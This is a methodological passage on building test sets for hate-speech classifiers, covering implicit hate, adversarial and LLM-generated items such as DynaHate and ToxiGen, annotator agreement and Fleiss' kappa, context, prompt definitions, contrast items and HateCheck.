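Some kinds of implied hostility are too rare in existing datasets to collect. Of the 2,500 apparently implicit posts that Wiegand and colleagues read, only about ten were abusive comparisons and about ten were sarcasm. A builder who wants to score either kind separately will probably have to commission new items.

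Wiegand, Geulig and Ruppenhofer (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Comparisons*, focused on comparisons that insult someone without using an abusive word. They had crowdworkers supply the comparisons and took several measures to keep the set representative and unbiased. Focusing on one type also gives the hateful items a similar form, which makes it easier to find harmless items that share it, as Wiegand and colleagues point out in their other paper.

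Experts have the most control because they can decide in advance what each item should test. HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts, covers 29 cases. According to Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, its designers chose these cases after reviewing the literature and interviewing 21 NGO workers. But experts can only test for what they think of, and a small team tends to reuse the same sentence patterns.

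### Items written to fool a model: Learning from the Worst

Vidgen and colleagues built a dataset that Paschalides and colleagues call Dynamic and other researchers call DynaHate. Trained annotators tried to write texts that a classifier would mislabel, and they saw its label for each text immediately. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on the new texts, and the annotators started again.

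The first classifier was RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, trained on 468,928 entries from 11 earlier datasets. From the second round on, half the entries were originals and half were edited versions with the opposite label. The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's prediction.

| Round | What the annotators wrote | Entries | Hateful entries | Hateful entries that fooled the model |
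|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that might fool the model | 11,157 | 7,197 | 49.2% |
| 2 | Texts based on a list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 5,010 | 29.7% |
| 3 | Altered versions of real hateful posts | 9,950 | 4,979 | 35.1% |
| 4 | The same, with one target group assigned to each annotator | 10,152 | 5,076 | 31.7% |

The model missed more hate in round 3 than in round 2, despite its extra training. Real posts may have given annotators better ideas than the list of weaknesses did. Round 3 also had a larger share of animosity, Vidgen and colleagues' term for abuse expressed implicitly or subtly. Over the last three rounds, the model missed 46.4% of animosity and 18.2% of threats.

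At least one other annotator checked each edited version and each entry from round 1. In later rounds, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model. Experts reviewed disputed entries. In round 1, they reviewed about 1,000, and the team discarded 385.

All this was expensive. Twenty annotators worked flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour, and the project also needed experts in online hate and a system that could return the model's classifications quickly.

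The checks also exposed flaws in the writing. In round 2, some annotators had reused the pattern "[GROUP] are [negative attribute]" and changed only the group, which made the entries easy to classify, so the team banned such templates. Other entries were unrealistic because annotators had tried too hard to exploit a listed weakness. The model had also learned individual annotators' habits, and its score dropped substantially on text by people whose work it hadn't seen. About half of each test set therefore comes from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data.

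Most of the hate in DynaHate is direct, despite the dataset's reputation for subtlety. About 83% of it contains no word from a profanity list, according to *ToxiGen*, a 2022 paper described below. But only 23% of the hateful entries in rounds 2 to 4 are classed as animosity, the subtler category, while two thirds are derogation (open attacks, insults and demeaning statements). *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) divides DynaHate into explicit and implicit hate by whether a post contains slurs or epithets. That rule classes sentences like "I despise [GROUP]" as implicit, so they raise a classifier's score on implicit hate without testing whether it can infer hate that isn't stated openly.

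### Why fooling one model makes an unfair test

Items chosen because they fooled one model are likely to be harder for that model than for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 models on tasks other than hate speech. They used one model at a time to remove easy items from a test set, then scored all 18 on what was left.

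Filtering generally lowered every model's score, but the model used as the filter usually dropped several places in the ranking. The choice of filter also changed how the other models ranked. Stronger filtering models left items on which human annotators had agreed less, so comparisons came to depend on the most disputed labels.

They have less evidence on items that people write to fool a model, because few such datasets existed. In two rounds of one dataset aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored no better than chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. They advise testing many models and never judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

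A poor score on DynaHate may therefore exaggerate a RoBERTa classifier's weakness. The bias is probably milder than in a filtered set, since the team also kept entries that failed to fool the model, which make up about 63% of the dataset.

### Items generated by a language model: ToxiGen

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, all generated with GPT-3. For each group, about half the statements were meant to be toxic and half benign. Collected posts often lack this balance. Wiegand and colleagues found that 67% to 94% of SBIC posts mentioning any of six identity groups are abusive, depending on the group, so the group's name alone is a strong clue to the label.

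For each statement, the team showed GPT-3 a few example sentences about a group and kept the sentence it wrote next. For 14,174 of the statements, a version of the HateBERT classifier also influenced the choice of words to make them harder for a classifier to label correctly. About 98% of the statements contain no word from a profanity list.

The main check is label validity, the share of items whose intended label human judges confirm. Annotators rated a random sample of 8,960 statements. They confirmed at least 90% of the statements intended as benign, but only 58% of those intended as toxic and produced without the classifier's influence, and 67% of those produced with it. A perfect classifier scored against the intended labels would therefore seem to miss 33% to 42% of the statements intended as toxic. The paper's abstract reports that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate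 speech, but that figure covers only statements they had already judged toxic.

When a classifier guides generation, some statements may also get past it because they are no longer hateful. In a smaller test, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the same 125 prompts with and without classifier guidance. Annotators confirmed 68% of the toxic statements generated without guidance, but only 40% of those generated with it. The larger sample, which didn't match the prompts, showed the opposite pattern, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

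Only statements that people have labelled belong in a test set. Hartvigsen and colleagues built one from 792 statements, each rated by three annotators. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) uses a human-labelled version with 940 test statements, 406 of them hateful. Generated statements still take less labelling than found posts. To confirm 1,000 toxic items, people would have to read roughly 1,500 to 1,700 statements at ToxiGen's rates, compared with about 4,600 tweets at Latent Hatred's.

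### Generated items share a style

Annotators thought humans wrote 90.5% of the statements in ToxiGen's test set, but a statement's style may still reveal its label even when the vocabulary doesn't. GPT-3 copied the style of its examples, and the benign examples came largely from blogs and news articles, while the toxic ones came from hate forums and Reddit.

Training on ToxiGen helped far more with generated text than with human writing. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic item higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. Training raised HateBERT's AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred, which consists of real tweets.

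ToxiGen also has the bias that Phang and colleagues describe. Before this training, HateBERT's AUC was 0.72 on the ordinary test statements and 0.44 on those it had helped generate. A second classifier, which had played no part in the generation, had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.59.

Like GPT-3, newer models write less varied text than people do. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that as the amount of text increases, vocabulary grows much faster in human text than in synthetic text, whichever model wrote it. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) reports that one model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common toxic term appeared in the human data. That study concerned explicit toxicity, but a keyword-free set can also repeat a stock phrase or argument.

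Asking the model to write as different kinds of people makes its wording slightly more varied. *PersonaHate* (2026) used this method and compared 5,000 of its texts with 5,000 from HateBenchSet, an earlier generated dataset. The new texts contained 25,129 different words, compared with 13,593 in the older ones, but the reported ratios imply that the new texts were about 60% longer, which would account for part of the difference. The share of distinct two-word and three-word sequences rose by only about 3%.

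Refusals are another source of bias. Wang and colleagues note that safety training often makes language models decline to write anything resembling hateful text, so generated data can't cover the full range of hate speech. The builder should record which groups and types of hate the model refused to write about, and fill those gaps from another source.

### A coverage checklist

Whatever the source, the builder should decide what the set has to cover before collecting items, then count what it actually contains.

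| Dimension | What to include | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | Every group the policy protects, and some items that name no group | Each group also appears in harmless items |
| Type of implication | The six Latent Hatred categories, plus jokes, comparisons and reasoned arguments | Rare types have enough items for a separate score |
| Degree of keyword-free | Items with negative verbs such as "steal", items with no negative words, and items that need specific knowledge | Each degree has its own slice |
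| Topic | Several subjects for each group, including everyday ones | No topic word appears almost only in hateful items |
| Length | Single remarks and posts of several sentences | Hateful and harmless items about each group have similar lengths |

Large datasets can fail these checks. DynaHate has 2,278 entries aimed at Black people but only 410 aimed at Arabs. ToxiGen's toxic and benign statements have similar average lengths overall, but those about women average 81 characters when toxic and 64 when benign.

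The more items a slice has, the more precise its score. If a classifier catches half of 100 items, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 10 percentage points. With 30 items, it is about 18. Covering every combination of 13 groups, six types and three degrees would take 234 slices, or 23,400 hateful items at 100 each. Most builders can't collect that many, so they should aim for enough items in each group, each type and each degree separately, and make sure no type occurs with only one group.

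### Screening for listed terms

Before labelling begins, the builder should run a word list over every candidate item, including the harmless ones, and have a person check each match. If the builder removes listed words only from hateful items, a slur becomes a sign that an item is harmless, and a classifier can exploit that.

People also have to read the items that the list doesn't match. ElSherief and colleagues used a classifier and two word lists to remove tweets, but crowdworkers still considered 933 of the remaining tweets explicitly hateful, or 16% of all the hate they found. The readers should mark any openly hostile wording, and the items they mark can go into a separate explicit slice for comparison.

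Coded hate symbols should also have their own slice, because they test whether a classifier knows the code. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed and found that 15 contained such a symbol, for example an abbreviated white-supremacist slogan in a hashtag. Someone who knows the code can recognise the hostility at once, much as with a slur, but the symbol means nothing to anyone else.

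## Labelling the items and deciding how much context to show

Once slurs are screened out, the label on a hateful item depends on how annotators interpret it. To label "Throw every [SLUR] out of this country", they only have to recognise the slur and the demand. With "This was a safe street until [GROUP] moved in", they have to infer the unstated claim that the group made the street dangerous, then decide whether the writer meant it and whether it amounts to hate. Careful annotators can disagree at any of these steps, so a contextual test set needs a measure of how much they agree on its labels.

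### Fleiss' kappa

The share of cases in which annotators agree is easy to calculate but too generous, because two people who choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, as *HateBR* (2021) explains, extends it to more than two:

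κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, meaning the share of annotator pairs that gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all the labels given and adding up the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

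Suppose three annotators label ten posts. If all three agree on a post, every pair matches and agreement on that post is 1. If they split two to one, only one of the three pairs matches and agreement is 1/3. Here are three invented sets:

| | Mostly explicit | Mostly implicit | Hardly any hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that all three call hateful | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Posts that all three call not hateful | 4 | 2 | 8 |
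| Posts that two of the three call hateful | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Posts that one of the three calls hateful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Observed agreement (P) | 0.867 | 0.600 | 0.867 |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.876 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

In the mostly explicit set, P is (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867. Half of the 30 labels are "hateful", so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.867 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.73.

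The last set has the same observed agreement, but only 2 of its 30 labels are "hateful". Annotators who almost always answer "not hateful" would agree 88% of the time by chance, so kappa falls just below zero. Similarly, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of their decisions about scams, but kappa was lower than for adult content, partly because scams were rare. A builder should publish the raw agreement next to kappa and calculate both for each slice.

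### Agreement on explicit and implicit hate

Published agreement scores for hate-speech data range from 0.19 to 0.98, according to Rahman and colleagues, though the studies use different statistics. Scores are usually lower for schemes with many categories than for a yes-or-no choice, which makes it hard to compare an explicit dataset with an implicit one. In HateBR, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments, the same annotators agreed much more on whether a comment was offensive than on how offensive it was.

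The most useful comparisons are therefore between categories in one dataset. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Introducing CAD*, 2021) labelled about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments for the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) and reported agreement separately for each kind of abuse. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) compared explicit and implicit hate in tweets, some of which included images.

| Dataset | What annotators had to decide | Kappa |
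|---|---|---|
| HateBR | Whether a comment is offensive | 0.74 |
| HateBR | How offensive it is | 0.46 |
| CAD | Whether a slur is used without hate | 0.75 |
| CAD | Whether a post abuses an identity group | 0.42 or 0.50 (the paper gives both) |
| CAD | Whether a post is counter-speech, which challenges abuse | 0.27 |
| Latent Hatred | Which type of implicit hate a tweet contains, if any | 0.61, later 0.55 |
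| *Deciphering Implicit Hate* | Hate labels overall | 0.40 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hate, offensive or neutral | 0.50 |

As expected, CAD's annotators agreed best on non-hateful slurs, where a visible word marks the posts to consider. They agreed less on abuse of identity groups, 58% of which was animosity, or implicit abuse. Latent Hatred's kappa of about 0.6 comes from research assistants whom ElSherief and colleagues had already trained on seven pilot batches, so it may be close to the best that training alone can achieve on such fine distinctions.

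*Deciphering Implicit Hate* found the opposite. Its annotators agreed more often on whether a tweet was implicitly hateful than on whether it was explicitly hateful. The paper offers two explanations. The guidelines explained implicit hate more fully because the team had expected trouble with it, and annotators often couldn't tell whether a slur was hateful or reclaimed without knowing who had written it.

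Detailed guidelines help most when annotators also discuss cases. In *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017), two annotators worked through a very detailed guideline over several rounds, then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.855 on 1,000 tweets that a classifier had flagged. Experts given only written rules can still disagree widely. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether tweets were open to prosecution. Agreement between the two who agreed most was 0.61 under UK law and 0.59 under Italian law, but average agreement under Greek law was 0.19.

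### One enforced definition or a record of disagreement

Test-set builders can train all annotators to apply one written definition, which researchers call prescriptive annotation, or ask each annotator for a personal judgement and keep every answer, which they call descriptive annotation. Disagreement in prescriptive annotation means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, while in descriptive annotation it shows how people read the post differently.

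CAD applies the prescriptive approach thoroughly. Its annotators trained for four weeks, and two of them labelled each entry independently. They then used the written guidelines to discuss every disagreement with an expert, who also reviewed the whole dataset for consistency. Some meanings became clear only through this process. For example, one comment opens with what looks like an insult to a politician, but the rest of the sentence shows that the writer is mocking people who talk that way.

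But a single final label hides how uncertain the annotators were at first. The agreed label can also be wrong, especially when a simple majority vote decides it. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier study of prejudice against East Asia in which annotation mistakes accounted for 27% of the classification errors.

*Hate Speech According to the Law* graded each tweet by how many of its three experts considered it open to prosecution, which preserved their disagreements. Three votes make a tweet prosecutable, two make it "likely", one makes it "unlikely", and none makes it not prosecutable. Graded labels also allow a classifier to be scored on how close its predicted probability is to the share of annotators who chose a label. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, a predicted probability of 67% matches their judgement, while 2% is far off.

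Many test sets use the majority label and drop posts without one. Paschalides and colleagues did this with comments from Measuring Hate Speech and posts from HateXplain, a dataset drawn from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab. Dropping posts without a majority label gives cleaner labels but probably removes implicit hate more often than explicit hate.

One enforced definition is better for testing moderation, because a moderator has to apply a single policy and the test needs a clear standard for what counts as an error. The builder should still keep the labels from before any discussion and report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed items. In the mostly implicit set above, annotators split on six out of ten posts. A classifier that correctly labelled all the undisputed posts and half of the disputed ones would be 70% accurate, and all its errors would be on posts that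 annotators had disagreed about.

As a cheap extra check, Rahman and colleagues suggest giving annotators some items twice. If annotators contradict their earlier answers, the item or the guideline is probably unclear. If they repeat their answers but disagree with one another, they really do read the post differently. Who the annotators are also matters, most obviously for reclaimed slurs, which members of the group concerned are best placed to judge.

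### When a miss is a defensible reading

Some keyword-free items express opinions that people argue for in ordinary politics. CAD's examples of animosity include a statement that [GROUP] faces no discrimination, and Latent Hatred contains a demand to end all immigration by [GROUP]. A critic can say that a classifier that doesn't flag such posts may have processed the implication correctly and still classed them as political opinions, perhaps false or unpleasant ones. If the test counted this as a miss, the critic could argue, its score would measure agreement with the test builder's politics, and training a model to score higher would produce a moderation system that removes legitimate debate.

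There is evidence for this objection. Some of Latent Hatred's labels look wrong, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*. One tweet labelled as a hateful stereotype links to a report that growing numbers of Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin. Even when a post's meaning is clear, the right label can depend on the country. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, notes that several European countries may treat genocide denial as hate speech, while the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States.

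A builder can limit the main score to items on which rival definitions agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) kept only the types of incident that are antisemitic under two competing definitions, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's and the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. They left out incidents whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel, such as support for boycotts. Their data consists of incident reports, not social media posts, but the same selection rule would work for posts.

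A rule that removes disputed items would still leave plenty of hateful posts without keywords. A post that says Hitler was right contains no slur, and few people would defend it as an ordinary political opinion. But the rule would also remove many of the posts that moderators find hardest, and a platform has to decide about those too. The disputed items are therefore worth keeping in a separate slice. The share of them that a classifier flags shows how strict it is, and the unflagged posts need not be counted as misses.

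A written policy also narrows the dispute over labels. If a platform's rules forbid calls to exclude a protected group from a country, a demand to bar all immigrants from [GROUP] breaks them, and a classifier given those rules makes an error if it lets the post through. Critics can still object to the rule, but their disagreement is then with the platform rather than the test. The objection to labels is strongest against benchmarks that combine clear and disputed items in one score without stating a policy.

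### Give annotators and classifiers the same context

A label can also be wrong for a classifier if the annotators had more or less context than it did. If they read the whole thread but the classifier gets one comment, the test penalizes the classifier for missing information. If only the classifier gets the thread, the test can mark a correct answer wrong. The test's builder has to choose how much external context to provide and give the same amount to the annotators and the classifier.

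In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how much showing context affects the labels. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Both groups judged whether the comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone away, which is a broader category than hate speech.

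The majority label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it. Only 16 comments were labelled toxic with context, so the group without context had missed more than half of them. That proportion is very uncertain with numbers this small, and some labels would probably have changed between any two groups of three annotators.

In a larger experiment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had crowdworkers label 10,000 comments with context and another 10,000 without. They found no evidence that context improved classifiers. BERT had an AUC of 0.76 without the previous comment, and versions given that comment scored 0.73 to 0.75. Google's Perspective rose from 0.79 to 0.82 with context, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in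 context were toxic, which left about 30 in each test sample.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset, once on their own and once with the earlier tweets in the thread. The share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10% with context, and it was 6% among tweets with more than five earlier ones. The Founta team had deliberately added tweets with offensive words, and many tweets that look abusive because of a swear word turn out to be friendly or harmless in the conversation. This may explain why context had the opposite effect from the one in the Wikipedia study.

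That experiment also shows that missing context can make a test set more lexical. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 when annotators didn't see the thread, but 0.39 when they did. Annotators who see only a single tweet apparently rely on its vocabulary, so a word filter will agree with their labels more often.

Labels can change for reasons other than context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined a collection of tweets in which 12% of the labels changed when annotators saw the conversation. The researchers read a selection of the tweets whose labels had changed and concluded that context had helped in 55% of them. In 14%, the tweet was unclear with or without the conversation, and the label was arbitrary. If that selection was typical, context accounted for changes to about 7% of all the labels.

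CAD doesn't report how many labels changed, because its annotators always read the full thread up to the entry they were labelling. They did record whether they had needed the earlier posts, and for the three types of abuse they had in roughly 25% to 32% of cases. Annotators often needed the thread to find out whom "they" referred to. In other cases the entry endorsed someone else's abuse. For example, one person wishes violence on a group and another replies "Go do it!" *Graphically Speaking* (2025) calls CAD the only high-quality dataset for abusive speech that gives annotators full conversation threads.

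Vidgen and colleagues tested BERT on CAD without giving it the threads. For abuse of identity groups, its recall was 60.1% on entries that annotators could judge without earlier posts and 25.3% on entries that required them. These results are from 2021, but any model would have the same problem with the second group, because the input lacked the necessary information.

Only a minority of posts depend on context, so an average over all posts can hide the benefit of showing it. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) ran Perspective with and without the previous post on sets of increasingly context-sensitive posts, and concluded that the benefit may be visible only in the most sensitive ones. A builder can find such posts by having one group label the items with the thread and another label the same items without it. Comparing the second group with a third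 that also labels without the thread would show how many labels change through ordinary disagreement.

Items whose label reliably depends on the thread should form their own slice, and the classifier should receive the thread with them. A test that supplies only the item's text should exclude them. More context isn't always better. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowdworkers several earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them all. The team switched to a single earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one being labelled, which forced the workers to read it.

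### Adding background written by a language model

For datasets of isolated posts, such as Latent Hatred, the thread is usually unavailable. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tried to supply general knowledge instead, by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short factual background for each tweet that explained obscure names, relevant events and any implied meaning. The researchers then trained a small neural network to classify each tweet from numerical representations of the tweet and its background.

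| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 on Latent Hatred |
|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 |
| Tweet plus entries from ConceptNet, an older database of general knowledge | 0.74 |
| Tweet and Gemini's background, joined as one text | 0.73 |
| Tweet and Gemini's background, represented separately | 0.75 |
| No trained classifier; Gemini labels the tweet itself | 0.70 |

The best method gained three points over the tweet alone and one point over ConceptNet. Two other ways of combining the tweet and background scored 0.71, slightly worse than using no background. On a set of misogynous memes, the best method gained six points.

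A gain of three points could mean that missing knowledge is only a small part of why classifiers fail on implicit hate, or that the background or the labels were poor. If a tweet's label is wrong, understanding the tweet better won't raise the score. Gemini also saw only the tweet, so it couldn't supply the speaker's identity or the earlier conversation, and the experiment doesn't show how much that information would have helped.

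The gain also may not have come entirely from knowledge. The prompt asked Gemini to identify implicit meaning and sarcasm, which is a large part of deciding whether a tweet is implicitly hateful. For one tweet that called for killing members of a religion, the background included a note that many definitions class such calls as hate speech. The classifier may sometimes have used Gemini's assessment of the tweet instead of facts about the world.

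The background also changed many more classifications than the net figure shows. With it added, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught before, some of them short and openly violent, possibly because a long neutral description diluted the hostility. It also newly flagged 187 harmless tweets. One warned that joining a far-right movement ruins people's lives, and the background's description of the movement's ideology apparently made the warning look hateful. Together these new errors affect 8% of the test set, so the background must have corrected errors on a similar or larger number of tweets for the score to rise.

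A clearer experiment would have people mark the tweets that require background knowledge, check that the generated background is accurate and contains no verdict, and measure the gain on those tweets alone.

### The definition in the prompt is part of the test

Prompted LLM classifiers also receive a definition of hate speech. The definition affects a score even before it is added to a prompt, because it determines how the test items are labelled. In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bunovska (2026) relabelled an extended version of HateCheck to fit six definitions, including two national laws and two platform policies, then ran two small models with and without each definition in the prompt. The results below are for Flan-T5-XL, a model from 2022.

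| Definition behind the labels | F1, no definition in prompt | F1, definition in prompt | False-positive rate, no definition | False-positive rate, definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 0.522 | 0.563 | 66% | 54% |
| Croatian law | 0.855 | 0.870 | 43% | 29% |
| Meta's policy | 0.855 | 0.864 | 43% | 32% |
| Reddit's policy | 0.766 | 0.813 | 54% | 39% |

Without a definition in the prompt, the model's answers are identical in every row, yet F1 ranges from 0.522 to 0.855 depending on which definition the labels follow. Bulgarian law, as Bunovska interprets it, doesn't cover attacks based on gender, sexual orientation or disability. Many posts that the model flagged are therefore false positives under that law but true positives under Croatia's. Adding the definition to the prompt made far less difference, never raising F1 by as much as 0.05.

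Adding the definition usually helped in this experiment. Across both models and all six definitions, F1 rose and the false-positive rate fell in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Meta's policy with Qwen2.5-3B, where neither measure improved.

Bateni's thesis found the reverse. He tested three models with two to three billion parameters on the original HateCheck, using either the benchmark's own definition or a structured version of it. He also varied whether the prompt included labelled examples. In 24 comparisons against a prompt with no definition, adding one significantly lowered macro-F1 in 11 and significantly raised it in 2. Both gains, of 7.5 and 7.0 points, came from the smallest model, Gemma-2, when the prompt had no examples. On average, the differences were under one point.

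Labelled examples helped much more when Bateni chose the ones most similar to each test item. These similar examples raised average macro-F1 from 80.7 to 90.0. But HateCheck's items come from templates, so the closest example to "I hate [GROUP]" can be almost the same sentence. Much of that gain would probably disappear on real posts.

The two theses probably conflict partly because Bunovska changed the labels to match each definition, whereas Bateni kept the original ones. The models, prompts and scores also differ, and neither study covers large current models. Earlier results on HateCheck are also mixed. Melis and colleagues found that using the benchmark's own definition lowered the macro-F1 of Llama-3, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, from 84.8 to 76.7, but raised Flan-T5-XL's from 72.2 to 76.0. They suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck during training, which would have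 inflated the score it got without a definition.

The prompt's wording also affects which errors a model makes. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral, a model from 2023, that merely offensive content isn't hate speech, its error rate on misleading non-hateful items fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Adding a sentence explaining that hate can be implicit reduced its error rate on a group of less typical hateful items from 18.8% to 15.7%. Two teams that test the same model on the same items can therefore get different recall because only one mentioned implicit hate in the prompt.

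Definitions may matter more when the hostility is implied. Halevy and colleagues, working mainly with GPT-4o (2024), found that definitions helped language models most with incidents involving rhetoric, such as traditional antisemitic tropes, whereas labelled examples helped more with physical acts such as assault. The Delft theses don't show whether definitions help with keyword-free posts, because they used HateCheck, which consists mostly of short sentences that state the hostility.

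Adding a definition can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its overall score. In 2026 tests by Paschalides and colleagues, a definition changed almost one in five of a small Qwen model's answers on Dynamic, but macro-F1 moved by less than a point. A larger version changed its answers on 21% of the texts, 7% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Even CoPE, which its developers trained specifically to apply written policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it received their definitions. This comparison didn't include the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, which always received a definition.

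Paschalides and colleagues found that splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether a post is abusive and whether it targets a protected group, significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. One model's recall on Dynamic fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it classified hateful texts as unintentional. The separate answers still show a reviewer which criterion decided the result.

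A lower score after adding a definition is also hard to interpret, because the model may be following the definition more faithfully than the annotators did. To check for this, a builder needs items whose correct label changes with the definition, for example when the definition covers a different target group. For the main test, annotators and model should use the same written definition, and the published results should include the full prompt, the score without a definition and the share of answers that the definition changed.

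## Choosing the non-hateful items

A fair test set needs non-hateful items as well as hateful ones. A classifier that flags every post would score 100% on a set containing only hateful items, even though it would also wrongly flag every harmless post.

Which non-hateful items a test set includes matters as much as whether it includes any. The word filter in the first section had a false-positive rate of 0% on Set A, whose harmless posts contained no slurs, and 50% on Set B, where half of the harmless posts contained slurs. Someone building a test set can make almost any classifier look precise by choosing harmless posts that look nothing like hate speech.

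### Easy non-hateful items inflate the score

A master's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam shows how large this effect can be. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, trained RoBERTa to separate the hateful tweets in the Davidson dataset from the clean ones, leaving out the large class of tweets that are offensive but not hateful. Kim then tested the model twice on the same 147 hateful tweets, first alongside clean tweets only and then with the offensive ones added. These are averages over five training runs:

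| | With 420 clean tweets | With 420 clean and 1,912 offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 67% |
| Precision | 93% | 8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Both columns use the same model and the same hateful tweets. The model looked nearly perfect on the first test because that test left out the non-hateful tweets that the model tends to misclassify. The model flagged 81% of those tweets as hateful when the second test included them.

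Precision fell partly because the added tweets made hate rarer in the data. But the type of tweet matters too. If 420 offensive tweets had replaced the 420 clean ones, precision would still have been only about 27%.

This is an extreme case, because the model's training data had contained no offensive tweets. When Kim trained it with offensive tweets in the non-hateful class, precision on the full test set rose to 42%, but recall fell to 46%. The first test had not measured the hard part of the task, which was separating hate from other offensive language.

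### Building contrast items

A contrast item is a non-hateful item that shares words or form with a hateful one. If a classifier flags both, it is probably reacting to what they share. One hateful item can have several contrast items, each of which keeps a different feature. These invented examples all relate to the keyword-free item "This was a safe street until [GROUP] moved in":

| Contrast item | What it shares with the hateful item |
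|---|---|
| "This was a safe street until the bypass opened." | The sentence pattern, but no group |
| "This street has felt safer since [GROUP] moved in." | The group and most of the words |
| "He says the street was safe until [GROUP] moved in. That's nonsense." | The whole hostile claim, which the writer rejects |
| "Burglars broke into a [GROUP] family's home on our street." | The group and the topic of crime |

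A builder can also score items in pairs and give credit only when the classifier labels both the hateful item and its contrast item correctly. A classifier that flags everything or nothing then scores 0%.

### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built HateCheck using functional testing, a method from software engineering in which testers feed a program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. They listed 59 possible tests, drawn from earlier research and their interviews with NGO workers. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag counter-speech, so the team included tests for that.

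Two rules helped cut the list to 29 tests. Each test had to work on a single English text without outside context, and its cases needed a clear label. The second rule excluded humour, because whether a joke is hateful often depends on the reader's values.

Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, rhetorical questions and altered spellings. The other 11 are made up of non-hateful contrast items, which the team wrote by changing hateful cases as little as possible. For example, "I love [GROUP]" is the counterpart of "I hate [GROUP]".

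The team wrote 460 templates, each a sentence with a gap for a group or slur, and filled the gaps to produce 3,495 cases. They wrote another 406 cases individually. The suite covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because each group appears in the same sentences, differences in accuracy between groups can't come from the rest of the wording. BERT trained on the Davidson dataset got 35% of these sentences right when they were about women and 69% to 74% when they were about any other group.

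Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per case. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, higher than for any of the collections of real posts discussed above. The team removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful and 1,165 not. Agreement was high partly because the cases average nine words and the team wrote each one to have a single clear label.

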